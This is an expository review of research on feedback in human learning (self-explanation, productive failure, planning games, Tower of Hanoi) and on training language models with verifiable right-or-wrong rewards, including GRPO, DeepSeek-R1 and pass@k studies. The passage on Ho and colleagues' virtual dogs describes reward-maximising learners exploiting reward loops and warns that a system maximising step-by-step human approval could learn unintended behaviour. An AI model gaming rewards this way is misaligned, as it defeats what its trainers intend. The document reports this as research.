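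The study was small and could not show that self-explanation caused the better results, because stronger students might do more of it. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues therefore tested this directly in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). They asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a passage about the circulatory system, while 10 others read the passage twice. The students who explained improved more. The passage taught facts and causes, not a method for solving problems, but the result suggests that teachers can encourage self-explanation.

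Prompting students to explain steps doesn't always help with mathematical examples. Barbieri and colleagues found smaller benefits from worked examples when the materials included prompts for self-explanation. Explaining a step takes effort, and a student who can't yet follow the example may write down a wrong or vague reason. This result doesn't contradict the 1989 study, which looked at students who explained things to themselves without being prompted. But it does cast doubt on the general advice to add a "why?" after every line.

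A ready-made explanation may also replace the student's own. Reinhard and colleagues explained every step in their worked examples to discourage eighth-graders from explaining the steps themselves, then compared these examples with problem solving in lessons on linear functions. Pupils who had expected to do well did better with problem solving at first, but the advantage was gone after three months. Pupils with lower expectations did equally well with both methods at first, but better with problem solving three months later. Because the researchers weakened the examples on purpose, the study is not a fair test of worked examples in general.

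### Attempting the problem before the lesson

The psychologist Manu Kapur argues that students can benefit from failing at a problem before anyone teaches them the method. He calls this productive failure. In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), he had one group of ninth-graders try to invent ways of measuring how much a set of numbers varies, then gave them a lesson on standard deviation, the usual measure. Another group had the lesson first and solved problems afterwards. Both groups learned the calculation about equally well, but the students who tried first understood the concept better and were better at applying what they had learned to new problems.

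Kapur argues that attempting a problem first brings to mind what students already know and shows them what their own methods can't do. A student who has tried measuring variation by the gap between the highest and lowest values can see from the lesson that this ignores all the other values. The method therefore requires teaching after the failure, not just telling students that they were wrong.

Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies comparing problem solving before and after instruction, and found an average effect size of 0.36 in favor of attempting problems first. This doesn't necessarily contradict the worked-example effect, because the studies behind the two findings made different comparisons. Sweller and Cooper compared studying solutions with solving problems, and found that studying solutions led to faster, more accurate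 work on familiar kinds of problem. Kapur gave both groups a lesson, either before or after they attempted problems, and found that attempting first improved understanding and transfer. A student who has no idea how to begin may still need an example first.

Attempting an answer before seeing the correct one doesn't always help. Corral and Carpenter (2024), in *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, taught undergraduates to recognize whether a study is a true experiment, meaning one that can show cause and effect. Some students judged each case before seeing the answer, while others saw the answer from the start. Across six experiments with 1,479 students in the analyses, the two groups did equally well on new cases. But choosing between two labels takes much less effort than inventing a statistic, and students can do it without learning anything about the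 limits of their own ideas.

### Sudoku for beginners

In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) taught a single Sudoku technique to adults who had never learned the game. The lesson combined a demonstration, explanations and practice. In Sudoku, each row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Learners had to find the digit for one green cell in a highlighted row or column.

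Suppose the digit is 1 and the green cell is in a column. The learner must rule out a 1 in the other eight cells of the column. Three already contain other digits. A 1 elsewhere in a 3 × 3 box rules out three more, and 1s in two crossing rows rule out the last two. Every puzzle also had a decoy, a digit that appeared just as often as the right one but left another cell open, so counting digits couldn't distinguish the right digit from the decoy.

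The tutorial went through one puzzle, referring only to particular digits and coloured cells and never stating a general rule. It explained any error before the learner could continue. The learner then practised on 25 puzzles with the green cell in the same position and the answer drawn from the same four digits. After a wrong answer, the computer explained what was wrong with that digit in that puzzle, for instance by pointing to another cell where it could still go. Once the learner corrected the error, the computer showed what ruled out each of the other cells. After a correct first answer, it only confirmed the answer.

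Of the 271 beginners, 88 met the standard for mastery, a predicted accuracy above 80% by the end of practice. Nam and McClelland inferred from each person's pattern of errors when that person had found the full method. About 35% of these 88 learners seemed to use it from the first practice puzzle, 55% by the third and 94% by the tenth. Most of the other 183 settled on choosing between the right digit and the decoy, which works half the time.

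The test had 64 puzzles, most of which differed from the practice puzzles in the digits, the position of the green cell, or whether the highlighted line was a row or a column. Learners had one attempt at each and were told only whether it was right. Among those who had mastered the technique, new digits made no detectable difference to speed or accuracy. Switching between rows and columns raised the average time in the first 16 puzzles from about 20 to 24 seconds and briefly lowered accuracy by a small amount. Moving the green cell lowered accuracy from 95% to 93% in the later puzzles. These people had learned a method that didn't depend on the grid in the tutorial.

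Afterwards, the researchers asked people to describe their strategy in enough detail for someone else to follow. Of the consistently successful learners who also solved the final puzzle, 60 gave descriptions that both raters considered valid, and 20 gave descriptions that at least one rater considered vague or incomplete. Those with valid descriptions had been less accurate than the others in practice (87% against 92%) but were more accurate in the test (95% against 92%). This fits Chi's findings on self-explanation. But people wrote their descriptions at the end, so some may have worked out the rule only when asked. Putting the method into words may have improved transfer, or something else may have made these people better at both.

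The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The people who failed also went through the tutorial, and they received more explanations in practice because they made more errors, so feedback in words was not enough by itself. None of the 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school reached mastery. Perhaps those courses teach people to follow this kind of reasoning, or perhaps people who are already good at it are more likely to take them. Either way, Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, which is a demanding requirement for people too.

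Nam and McClelland also trained a neural network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It needed about 100,000 presentations drawn from 300 different puzzles, and it failed completely when the test used new digits. They concluded that neural networks of the time needed far more data than people and generalized less well beyond it. They blamed training that changes the weights gradually and needs examples from the whole range of problems. They suggested, among other things, getting models to rely more on explanations and to pursue explicit goals. They also wanted researchers to study how a model reaches its answers, not just count the correct ones.

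The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which learned only from Sudoku puzzles, while the people had decades of language and schooling. The researchers also compared it with the third of the people who succeeded. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter experiment started from a pretrained model, but it used far too many attempts to show that models now learn as quickly as these people did. A closer comparison would fine-tune a pretrained model on the same few puzzles.

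### Do explanations add anything to the correct answer?

Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, reviewed research on using tests to help doctors learn and remember. They report that telling learners only whether an answer is right or wrong has little or no benefit, but giving them the correct answer helps. In most studies, adding an explanation brought no further gain. Because explanations also take time to read, the reviewers consider them possibly unnecessary.

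Corral and Carpenter reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the six experiments on recognizing true experiments. Students studied slides on research methods and then 12 imaginary studies. For each study, some students saw only the correct label, while others also saw an explanation, such as why the lack of random assignment was a problem. The test used only new cases. Averaged over the six experiments, explanations raised scores for classifying these cases from 59% to 67% (guessing would give 50%). On harder questions about what was wrong with a study or how to fix it, explanations raised scores from 35% to 40% (guessing would give 25%).

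One likely reason for the disagreement is that the final tests measured different things. A doctor who has to remember which drug treats a disease needs only the correct answer, and repeating the question later mostly tests memory for it. But a student who has to judge an unfamiliar study needs to understand why an answer is correct. In *Explanation Feedback Is Better Than Correct Answer Feedback for Promoting Transfer of Learning* (2013), Butler, Godbole and Marsh compared the two kinds of test directly. Explanations gave no advantage on repeated questions but helped with new ones that required an inference. Fraundorf and colleagues cite this paper as a partial exception to the general pattern.

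Corral and Carpenter's task also had only two labels, so a student who chose "true experiment" learned the same thing from "wrong" as from "this is not a true experiment". Their comparison was therefore close to one between a right-or-wrong signal and an explanation, for which Van der Kleij and colleagues' averages would also predict a large difference. When a question has hundreds of possible answers, giving the correct one conveys much more information and leaves less for an explanation to add.

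The benefit of explanations may fade with time, which would limit their use to doctors, who need to remember things for years. In Corral and Carpenter's experiments, the advantage in classifying new cases was 12 to 14 percentage points on an immediate test, 5 to 7 after ten minutes, 5 after two days and 4 after a week. The last difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but the samples after two days and a week were smaller, which made a lasting benefit harder to detect. On the harder questions, explanations had a reliable advantage only in the two experiments with an immediate test, although the pooled results also favoured them.

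The two sides even disagree about what one study found. Fraundorf and colleagues list Corral and Carpenter's earlier paper, from 2020, among those in which explanations helped no more than giving the correct answer. Corral and Carpenter cite the same paper as evidence for explanations, though they say it compared them with corrective feedback, which tells students the correct answer and whether their own was right.

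Multi-step problems have features of both cases. In the algebra example, a student who is given the correct answer can substitute 7 into each line to find where the equation stops being true, but still needs the rule to solve the next equation. Classifying studies and remembering medical facts both differ a lot from working through a long solution, so any estimate of how much an explanation adds for long solutions is partly a guess.

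## What feedback teaches people to plan ahead?

Planning ahead means comparing possible futures before acting. A teacher who sees only the actions can't tell how the learner made that comparison. A chess player, for example, may find a good move through careful analysis or by luck. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* by using a game in which people have to click to look ahead. This let the researchers compare feedback on how people planned with feedback on the moves they chose.

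### A game that makes planning visible

The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners in three steps. There are six routes, and every location on them hides a gain or a loss. Clicking on a location reveals its amount and costs $1 in game money, and the player must finish clicking before the spider moves. Gains and losses are equally likely, and the amounts are at most $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third.

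The corners matter most, so the best strategy, which Callaway and colleagues computed, is to click on corners until one shows +48 and then go straight to that corner without checking the locations on the way. If no corner shows +48, the player goes to the best one, and works backward from the corners only to break a tie.

Many people begin planning with the nearest locations. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, compare this to planning a first road trip by thinking about which nearby town to visit. By the tenth trip, the traveller might start with an attractive distant destination. The paper's method uses the order of a person's clicks to infer which of 79 planning strategies they are following.

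### What a click is worth

To score the clicks, Callaway and colleagues treated planning as a multi-step problem in its own right. At each point the player has some knowledge b and chooses an operation c, which is either a click or the decision to stop and move. The value of that operation is

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

where b′ is what the player knows afterwards and the maximum is over the operations c′ available next. For a click, r is the $1 fee, counted as a loss. For stopping, r is the expected gain from the best-looking route, and nothing follows. The computer starts with the cases where there is nothing left to reveal and works back to the beginning. A poor operation then has a loss:

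loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Under this formula, the loss from a mistake depends heavily on whether the player can recover from it. A rough calculation from the rewards puts the average profit per web at about $40 for the best strategy and zero for moving without looking, so moving without looking loses about $40 relative to the best strategy. A first click next to the spider loses at most $1, because the player can still inspect the corners afterwards.

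After a poor operation, the player had to wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss, so the wait acted as a score for that step. A player who moved without inspecting any locations waited 42 seconds. The computer also corrected the player by highlighting the locations worth inspecting or displaying a message that further clicks were unnecessary.

A second group received feedback only on the spider's first move. The worse the move was, the longer these players had to wait, and they also saw which direction would have been best. A third group practised without either kind of feedback, though they still won or lost money on each route.

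In the first experiment, 151 people practised on 10 webs and then took a test of 20 webs without feedback. On the test, choosing routes at random scores 0 and the best strategy scores 100. Later experiments used different people and tests, so scores are comparable only within the same row of the table.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
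| Longer game, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equal stakes at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

People who had received feedback on their planning began by inspecting a corner on 97.7% of the test webs, compared with about 65% in the other two groups. This habit statistically accounted for all of their advantage.

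Feedback on moves may have failed because it judged players by information they didn't have. Suppose a player finds +48 in the left corner and sensibly goes there. If an upper corner also holds +48 and the locations on the way there are better, the computer makes the player wait and shows that they should have gone up. A player who carelessly guesses "up" gets no penalty.

### How far the lesson carries

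In the longer game, people routed an aeroplane through five airports, with a higher fee for looking and larger stakes at the end. The advantage of feedback on planning carried over to this game and lasted at least a day. People practised separately for the game with equal stakes at every step, where no simple rule such as "start at the end" works. Feedback on planning still raised scores, but people given this feedback used a strategy close to the best one on only 16.8% of the webs, compared with 0.6% for people without feedback.

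The road trip was a harder test of transfer. After practising with the spider, people planned a cheap journey by typing city names into a search engine to find hotel prices. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, and hotel prices varied much more in those cities, so it was again useful to check the end first. Nearly everyone trained with feedback on planning had learned to do this in the spider game, yet they did it on only 46% of the road trips. They scored reliably better than people who had practised without feedback, but not better than people who had received feedback on their moves.

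Even this result probably overstates how much would transfer outside the laboratory. Before the road-trip task, Callaway and colleagues asked everyone what lesson they had learned and how it could help them plan a road trip. The researchers call their estimate a likely upper bound because both tasks were part of one experiment.

Callaway and colleagues also found that people kept using the taught strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage. It did little harm there, but the researchers want this problem solved before anyone uses such tutors for real decisions. People seem to have learned to look at the end first, without learning that this works when the stakes are highest at the end. The researchers suggest adding text that explains why another click would have been better.

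### Penalties and corrections together

Another experiment divided 417 people into four groups to separate the effects of the delays and the corrections. Those who received both scored 87.5, against 75.8 for those who received neither. Those who received only delays scored 77.7 and those who received only corrections scored 71.8, neither reliably different from the score for practice without feedback.

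Callaway and colleagues conclude that the correction and the delay both matter, and that the delay is especially important. The second claim looks weak, since delays alone raised scores by only about two points. The comparison was also uneven, because the correction stayed on the screen for as long as the player had to wait, and people with no penalty saw it for only one second. The delay may have helped by giving people time to study the correction.

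People can also judge some of their plans without a teacher. In *Learning planning strategies without feedback*, Srinivas, He and Lieder (2023) had 208 people play a similar spider game. One group played 30 webs and saw its score after each. The other played 120 webs but saw its score on only 30 of them. In the early rounds, the second group improved about as fast per web as the first, and both ended at a similar level.

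Srinivas and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how people might have learned. For 83% of the people who rarely saw a score, the best model included self-evaluation, in which players estimate how good a plan is from the amounts they have uncovered. The game makes this easy because the clicks reveal actual gains and losses, whereas a doctor whose patients never come back has much less information for judging a treatment. Even in the game, self-evaluation had limits, since in the later rounds people improved only on webs where they saw their score.

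### Verdicts on moves in the Tower of Hanoi

Feedback on moves can work when the player can see the whole problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs to reach a given arrangement, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Because nothing is hidden, a computer can calculate whether a move brings the player closer to the goal using only information the player also has.

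Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten puzzles with four disks for practice and then five puzzles with five disks and no feedback. Players could use at most one and a half times the smallest possible number of moves. There were 20 people in each of five groups:

| Feedback during practice | Practice puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
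|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 28% |
| Verdict on each move | 91.5% | 41% |
| Verdict on request | 62% | 35% |
| Subgoal alone | 52.5% | 22% |
| Subgoal and verdict on each move | 94% | 54% |

The verdict on each move was "good move +2" or "bad move −2". The subgoal was to have the three smaller disks stacked on one peg, so that the largest disk was free to move. This is a useful goal, but people who saw it without verdicts did slightly worse than those who had no help. Gupta and colleagues suspect that having two goals at once confused them. A picture of the subgoal also doesn't show how to reach it.

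People who could request a verdict seldom did, although it cost only one point and every wasted move cost ten.

The high success rates during practice partly reflect the help players received at the time. A player who saw "bad move" could often undo it and still finish within the limit. The harder puzzles are a better test of learning, though their statistics need careful interpretation. Gupta and colleagues report p-values of 0.039 for verdicts alone and 0.0007 for verdicts with a subgoal, both compared with no feedback. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feedback had no effect.

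The study does not state whether its analysis treated multiple puzzles attempted by the same person as independent, but it very likely did. The p-values for the practice puzzles are as small as 10⁻¹⁷, which groups of 20 people could hardly produce if each person counted once. Treating all 100 harder puzzles in each group as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the comparison of 41% with 28%, close to the reported figure.

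One person's results on different puzzles aren't independent, because someone who understands the method will tend to solve all of them. If the correlation between a person's results were 0.3, for example, 100 puzzles would provide as much information as about 45 independent ones. The p-value would then rise to about 0.19 for verdicts alone and about 0.01 for verdicts with a subgoal. The evidence that verdicts alone improved later performance is weak, but the evidence for verdicts with a subgoal looks more convincing.

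Gupta and colleagues also tested how people interpreted the verdicts. The players' moves mostly fitted a model in which people treat "good move" as evidence that the move will lead to a better result in the long run. A model in which they treat the +2 as an immediate reward fitted worse. But the better model makes the same predictions as one in which the verdict simply biases the player's choice, so we can't tell from the fit whether people learned something lasting.

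### Rewards that people intend as messages

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, players who undid a good move lost the two points they had just gained for it, so going back and forth gained them nothing. Teachers who make up their own rewards often let learners gain from such loops. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. The direct route took four steps. After each step, the trainer chose a response from a scale that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

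Suppose a trainer praises a dog for each of the first three steps along the path to a house, gives it a treat for entering, and ignores steps backward. If praise is worth 0.5 and a treat is worth 1, the direct route earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. With ten steps available, a dog that wants as much reward as possible can step forward and back three times before walking into the house, which earns 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. If the training never has to end, the dog can earn even more by staying outside and repeating the praised steps.

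In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave rewards that contained at least one such loop. Many went further than the imaginary trainer and rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Praise for a correct step makes sense if the trainer means "that was right" and expects the dog to understand. Ho and colleagues argue that people use rewards this way, as messages about what to do.

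A learner can be built to read them as messages. It considers each behaviour the trainer might want and applies Bayes' rule:

P(behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

Praise for a step makes behaviours that include it more probable. The learner isn't adding up rewards, so there is no incentive to repeat the step for more praise.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train either a learner that treated rewards as messages or one that maximised the total reward. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the first consistently went into the house. The reward-maximising learners found loops and went round them, and their trainers did not cut the rewards for steps along the way, even after several rounds. The task was learnable, since a simulated trainer that rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong steps succeeded with every type of learner.

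People had less success training reward-maximising learners that worked out the consequences of their actions from a model of the garden than those that built up habits by trial and error. The planners could exploit a loop as soon as they had seen the rewards. A system that maximises the sum of people's step-by-step approval could therefore learn something its teachers never wanted, even if every verdict was sensible. Real dogs also get tired or want to go indoors, and these motives, which Ho and colleagues left out, may hide the flaw in everyday training.

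### Rules and advice in words

Verbal explanations avoid the ambiguity of a reward, but they can also hinder learning. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people studied explanations of how to play a simple two-player game. A program had learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. Some explanations improved people's understanding and others made it worse.

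Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to how complicated a rule is to state and how much a person has to keep track of while applying it. A rule that is simple to state can still require keeping track of a lot. For example, a beginner may have to imagine every possible move to follow the rule "Choose a move that creates two threats at once."

Their own experiment taught merge sort to people with no programming background. This sorting method relies on a smaller skill, merging two rows of numbers that are already in order. To merge 2, 7 with 4, 5, the learner compares the first number in each row, takes the smaller one and repeats, which gives 2, 4, 5, 7. People who learned merging first understood the material better than those who learned sorting first, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Explanations generated by the program helped people adapt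 their strategies and perform better. The subgoal in the Tower of Hanoi may have failed because players saw it without first practising the moves needed to reach it.

Advice can also come from another learner. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played unfamiliar video games made of coloured squares. They had to discover what each colour did and how to win, with 15 lives for four levels. Some learned only from their own experience, while others also read advice that a person or computer model had written after playing the same game. Advice sped up learning by helping people avoid dangerous objects and make key discoveries sooner.

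Colas and colleagues built a model of how this could work. It combines experience E and language L to judge a theory T of the game's rules:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed theory T would write advice L. Suppose yellow squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and a player would write "avoid yellow" with probability 0.2 if they believed yellow was deadly and 0.01 if they didn't. After reading the advice, the learner should be about 95% sure that yellow squares are deadly, without having lost a life. A game with just five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, so even a short warning can save the learner a lot of searching.

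The advice is limited by the earlier player's understanding, and the researchers checked the messages for false statements as well as useful ones. In their model, advice affects only what the learner believes about the rules, while a separate part of the program tries out sequences of moves and chooses between them. The people in the spider game, by contrast, had been given the rules in the instructions and had to learn which consequences to look at first.

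## When is a right-or-wrong signal enough to train a model?

A language model can attempt practice problems millions of times, and with that much practice, a right-or-wrong signal has sometimes produced large gains in difficult mathematics. In other experiments, models learned nothing from the signal. The result depends largely on whether the model already solves the problems occasionally, because the usual training method compares its successes with its failures.

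### Comparing attempts at the same problem

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example eight.
2. A verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
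4. Training changes the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The number from the third step is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

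An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second neural network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which is simpler and takes less compute. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy, and usually includes the penalty for drifting from a reference policy. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as in REINFORCE with a single score at the end.

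### Groups that teach nothing

The model learns from the verdicts only when the group contains both successes and failures. If all eight attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the average. Subtracting the average from each score leaves 0, so the verdicts don't change the weights. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every score and the average are then 1.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

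P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

With eight attempts per group, about 8% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers, when the success rate is 1%. The share rises to 99% at a 50% success rate and falls back to 8% at a 99% success rate. Doubling the group size to sixteen raises the share of mixed groups at a 1% success rate from 8% to 15%, which is slightly less than double.

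The success rate falls quickly toward zero as solutions get longer. The table shows this for solutions of 20 steps, assuming that the steps are independent and that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

| Success rate for each step | Success rate for 20 steps | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% makes a mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers, about seven times as likely. Training can therefore start slowly and speed up, as each improvement produces more groups the model can learn from. But if the success rate starts close enough to zero, the model may never start improving.

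### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case in which a right-or-wrong signal was nearly enough is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large pretrained model, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

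At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. After 10,400 steps, the model had made more than five million attempts.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give the final single-attempt accuracy as 71.0%.

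The model's solutions also became much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches more often, although it wasn't directly rewarded for either habit. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer attempts. After 8,200 steps, the researchers doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and solution length jumped.

DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same project, reports that in early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially.

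A 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics did improve, so size can't be the full explanation. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. Perhaps the specialised model succeeded often enough at the start to produce groups of attempts with both right and wrong answers.

### What DeepSeek and others added

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was good at competition mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make the more practical DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used several stages:

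- They fine-tuned the model on thousands of demonstrations written in a conversational style.
- They trained it with right-or-wrong signals again, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
- They fine-tuned it on a mixture of reasoning and other material, including writing.
- They finished with more reinforcement learning, in which a verifier scored the reasoning tasks and learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

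After training on the demonstrations, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME, but further reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8%, barely more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The improvement was much larger on a test of following instructions exactly, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 46.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Most of the additional stages seem to have made the model more useful without making it much better at mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after its training, so it hadn't simply memorised the older ones.

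Developers still train models with right-or-wrong signals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act and use tools, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a common way to fine-tune models. The clearest published addition to this method is on-policy distillation. Companies disclose much less about how they train their strongest commercial models, so it is hard to know how much of those models' ability comes from right-or-wrong signals alone.

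### A puzzle with no first success

Some tasks are too hard for a model to solve even once. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this problem with a maze-like puzzle in which several branches lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of which points are connected and must write the path from the centre to a named point at the end of one branch.

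The hard version had ten branches of length 10. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, never produced a correct path. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it without error would be right about one time in ten, so this model probably couldn't follow a long branch reliably, let alone search all ten.

The researchers tried four training methods, and all of them stayed at zero:

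- Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO scores each step by making extra attempts from just before and just after it. A step gets a positive score if it raises the chance of finishing correctly.
- Rewarding Progress does something similar, but a different model, known as the prover, makes the extra attempts.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for having at least one success among several attempts, which should encourage variety.

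Plain Dr. GRPO failed, as the arithmetic predicts. VinePPO scores individual steps, but it has the same weakness. If no continuation succeeds either before or after a step, the step's score is 0 − 0 = 0. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress never produced a single success, even though Prakash and Buvanesh trained them for about five times as long as the other two methods to allow for their slower updates.

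Rewarding Progress still failed to train the model when the researchers gave it stronger provers, including one that solved the hard puzzle about 65% of the time and another that solved it about 85% of the time. These provers produced non-zero scores for roughly half of the steps or more, but the model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers think the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A step that helps a capable solver may not help one that can't carry out the rest of the solution.

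When nearly every attempt fails, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning penalises failures heavily, which can also make the model repeat itself. Limiting changes to the policy more tightly prevented the repetition, but the model still didn't learn the task.

The researchers wrote their own versions of some methods that had no official code, so programming mistakes could explain the result. They checked this on an easier puzzle with three branches of length 3, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. All four methods learned it, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. So even if step scores can't produce a first success, they can speed up learning once the model has some.

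### Which easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to plain Dr. GRPO and changed only the training problems. They mixed the hard puzzles with equal numbers of easier ones, and some mixtures worked.

| Easier puzzles added | Learned the hard puzzle? | Method the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length 2 | No | Looking up the destination in the list |
| Two branches of length 5 | No | Trying only two branches |
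| Five branches of length 5 | Yes | A search that also worked on the hard puzzle |
| All three kinds | Yes | A search that also worked on the hard puzzle |

In the two failures, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. The model had learned shortcuts that worked on the easy puzzles. Medium puzzles, with five branches of length 5, were easy enough to solve occasionally but too complicated for those shortcuts, so the model had to learn to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another. A model trained only on medium puzzles solved the hard ones about 65% of the time.

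The right intermediate problems may be hard to find for other tasks. The researchers suggest including everything available, since the mixture of all three kinds worked without anyone having to choose. Ordering or mixing problems by difficulty is called a curriculum. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also produce the first success, but the researchers deliberately excluded it.

This result comes from one small model on one artificial puzzle, and the researchers say it is unclear how far it extends to mathematics or programming. A curriculum also needs some problems that the model can already solve. For an unsolved research problem, it may be hard to find easier versions that require the same skills.

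### New abilities or more reliable ones?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could already solve some AIME problems before its training. The training may have added new ways to reason, or it may have made the model use its existing ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

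Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. After training, it solves eight of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen to 48%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, increased the number of problems the model could solve.

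With hundreds of attempts, a model can get a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess would rarely pass all the tests.

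Yue and colleagues also report that the untrained model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present before training, although this part of the analysis used only two problems.

They don't claim that reinforcement learning can never add abilities. More attempts per problem during training helped slightly, and they leave open whether much larger-scale training would change the result. *ProRL*, another paper from 2025, reports that it does. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite *ProRL* as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

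*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides weaker counterevidence. Three trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a clear lead over their untrained versions as the number of attempts, k, increased. But the comparison stopped at k = 16, and the untrained models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed many more attempts than that to catch up.

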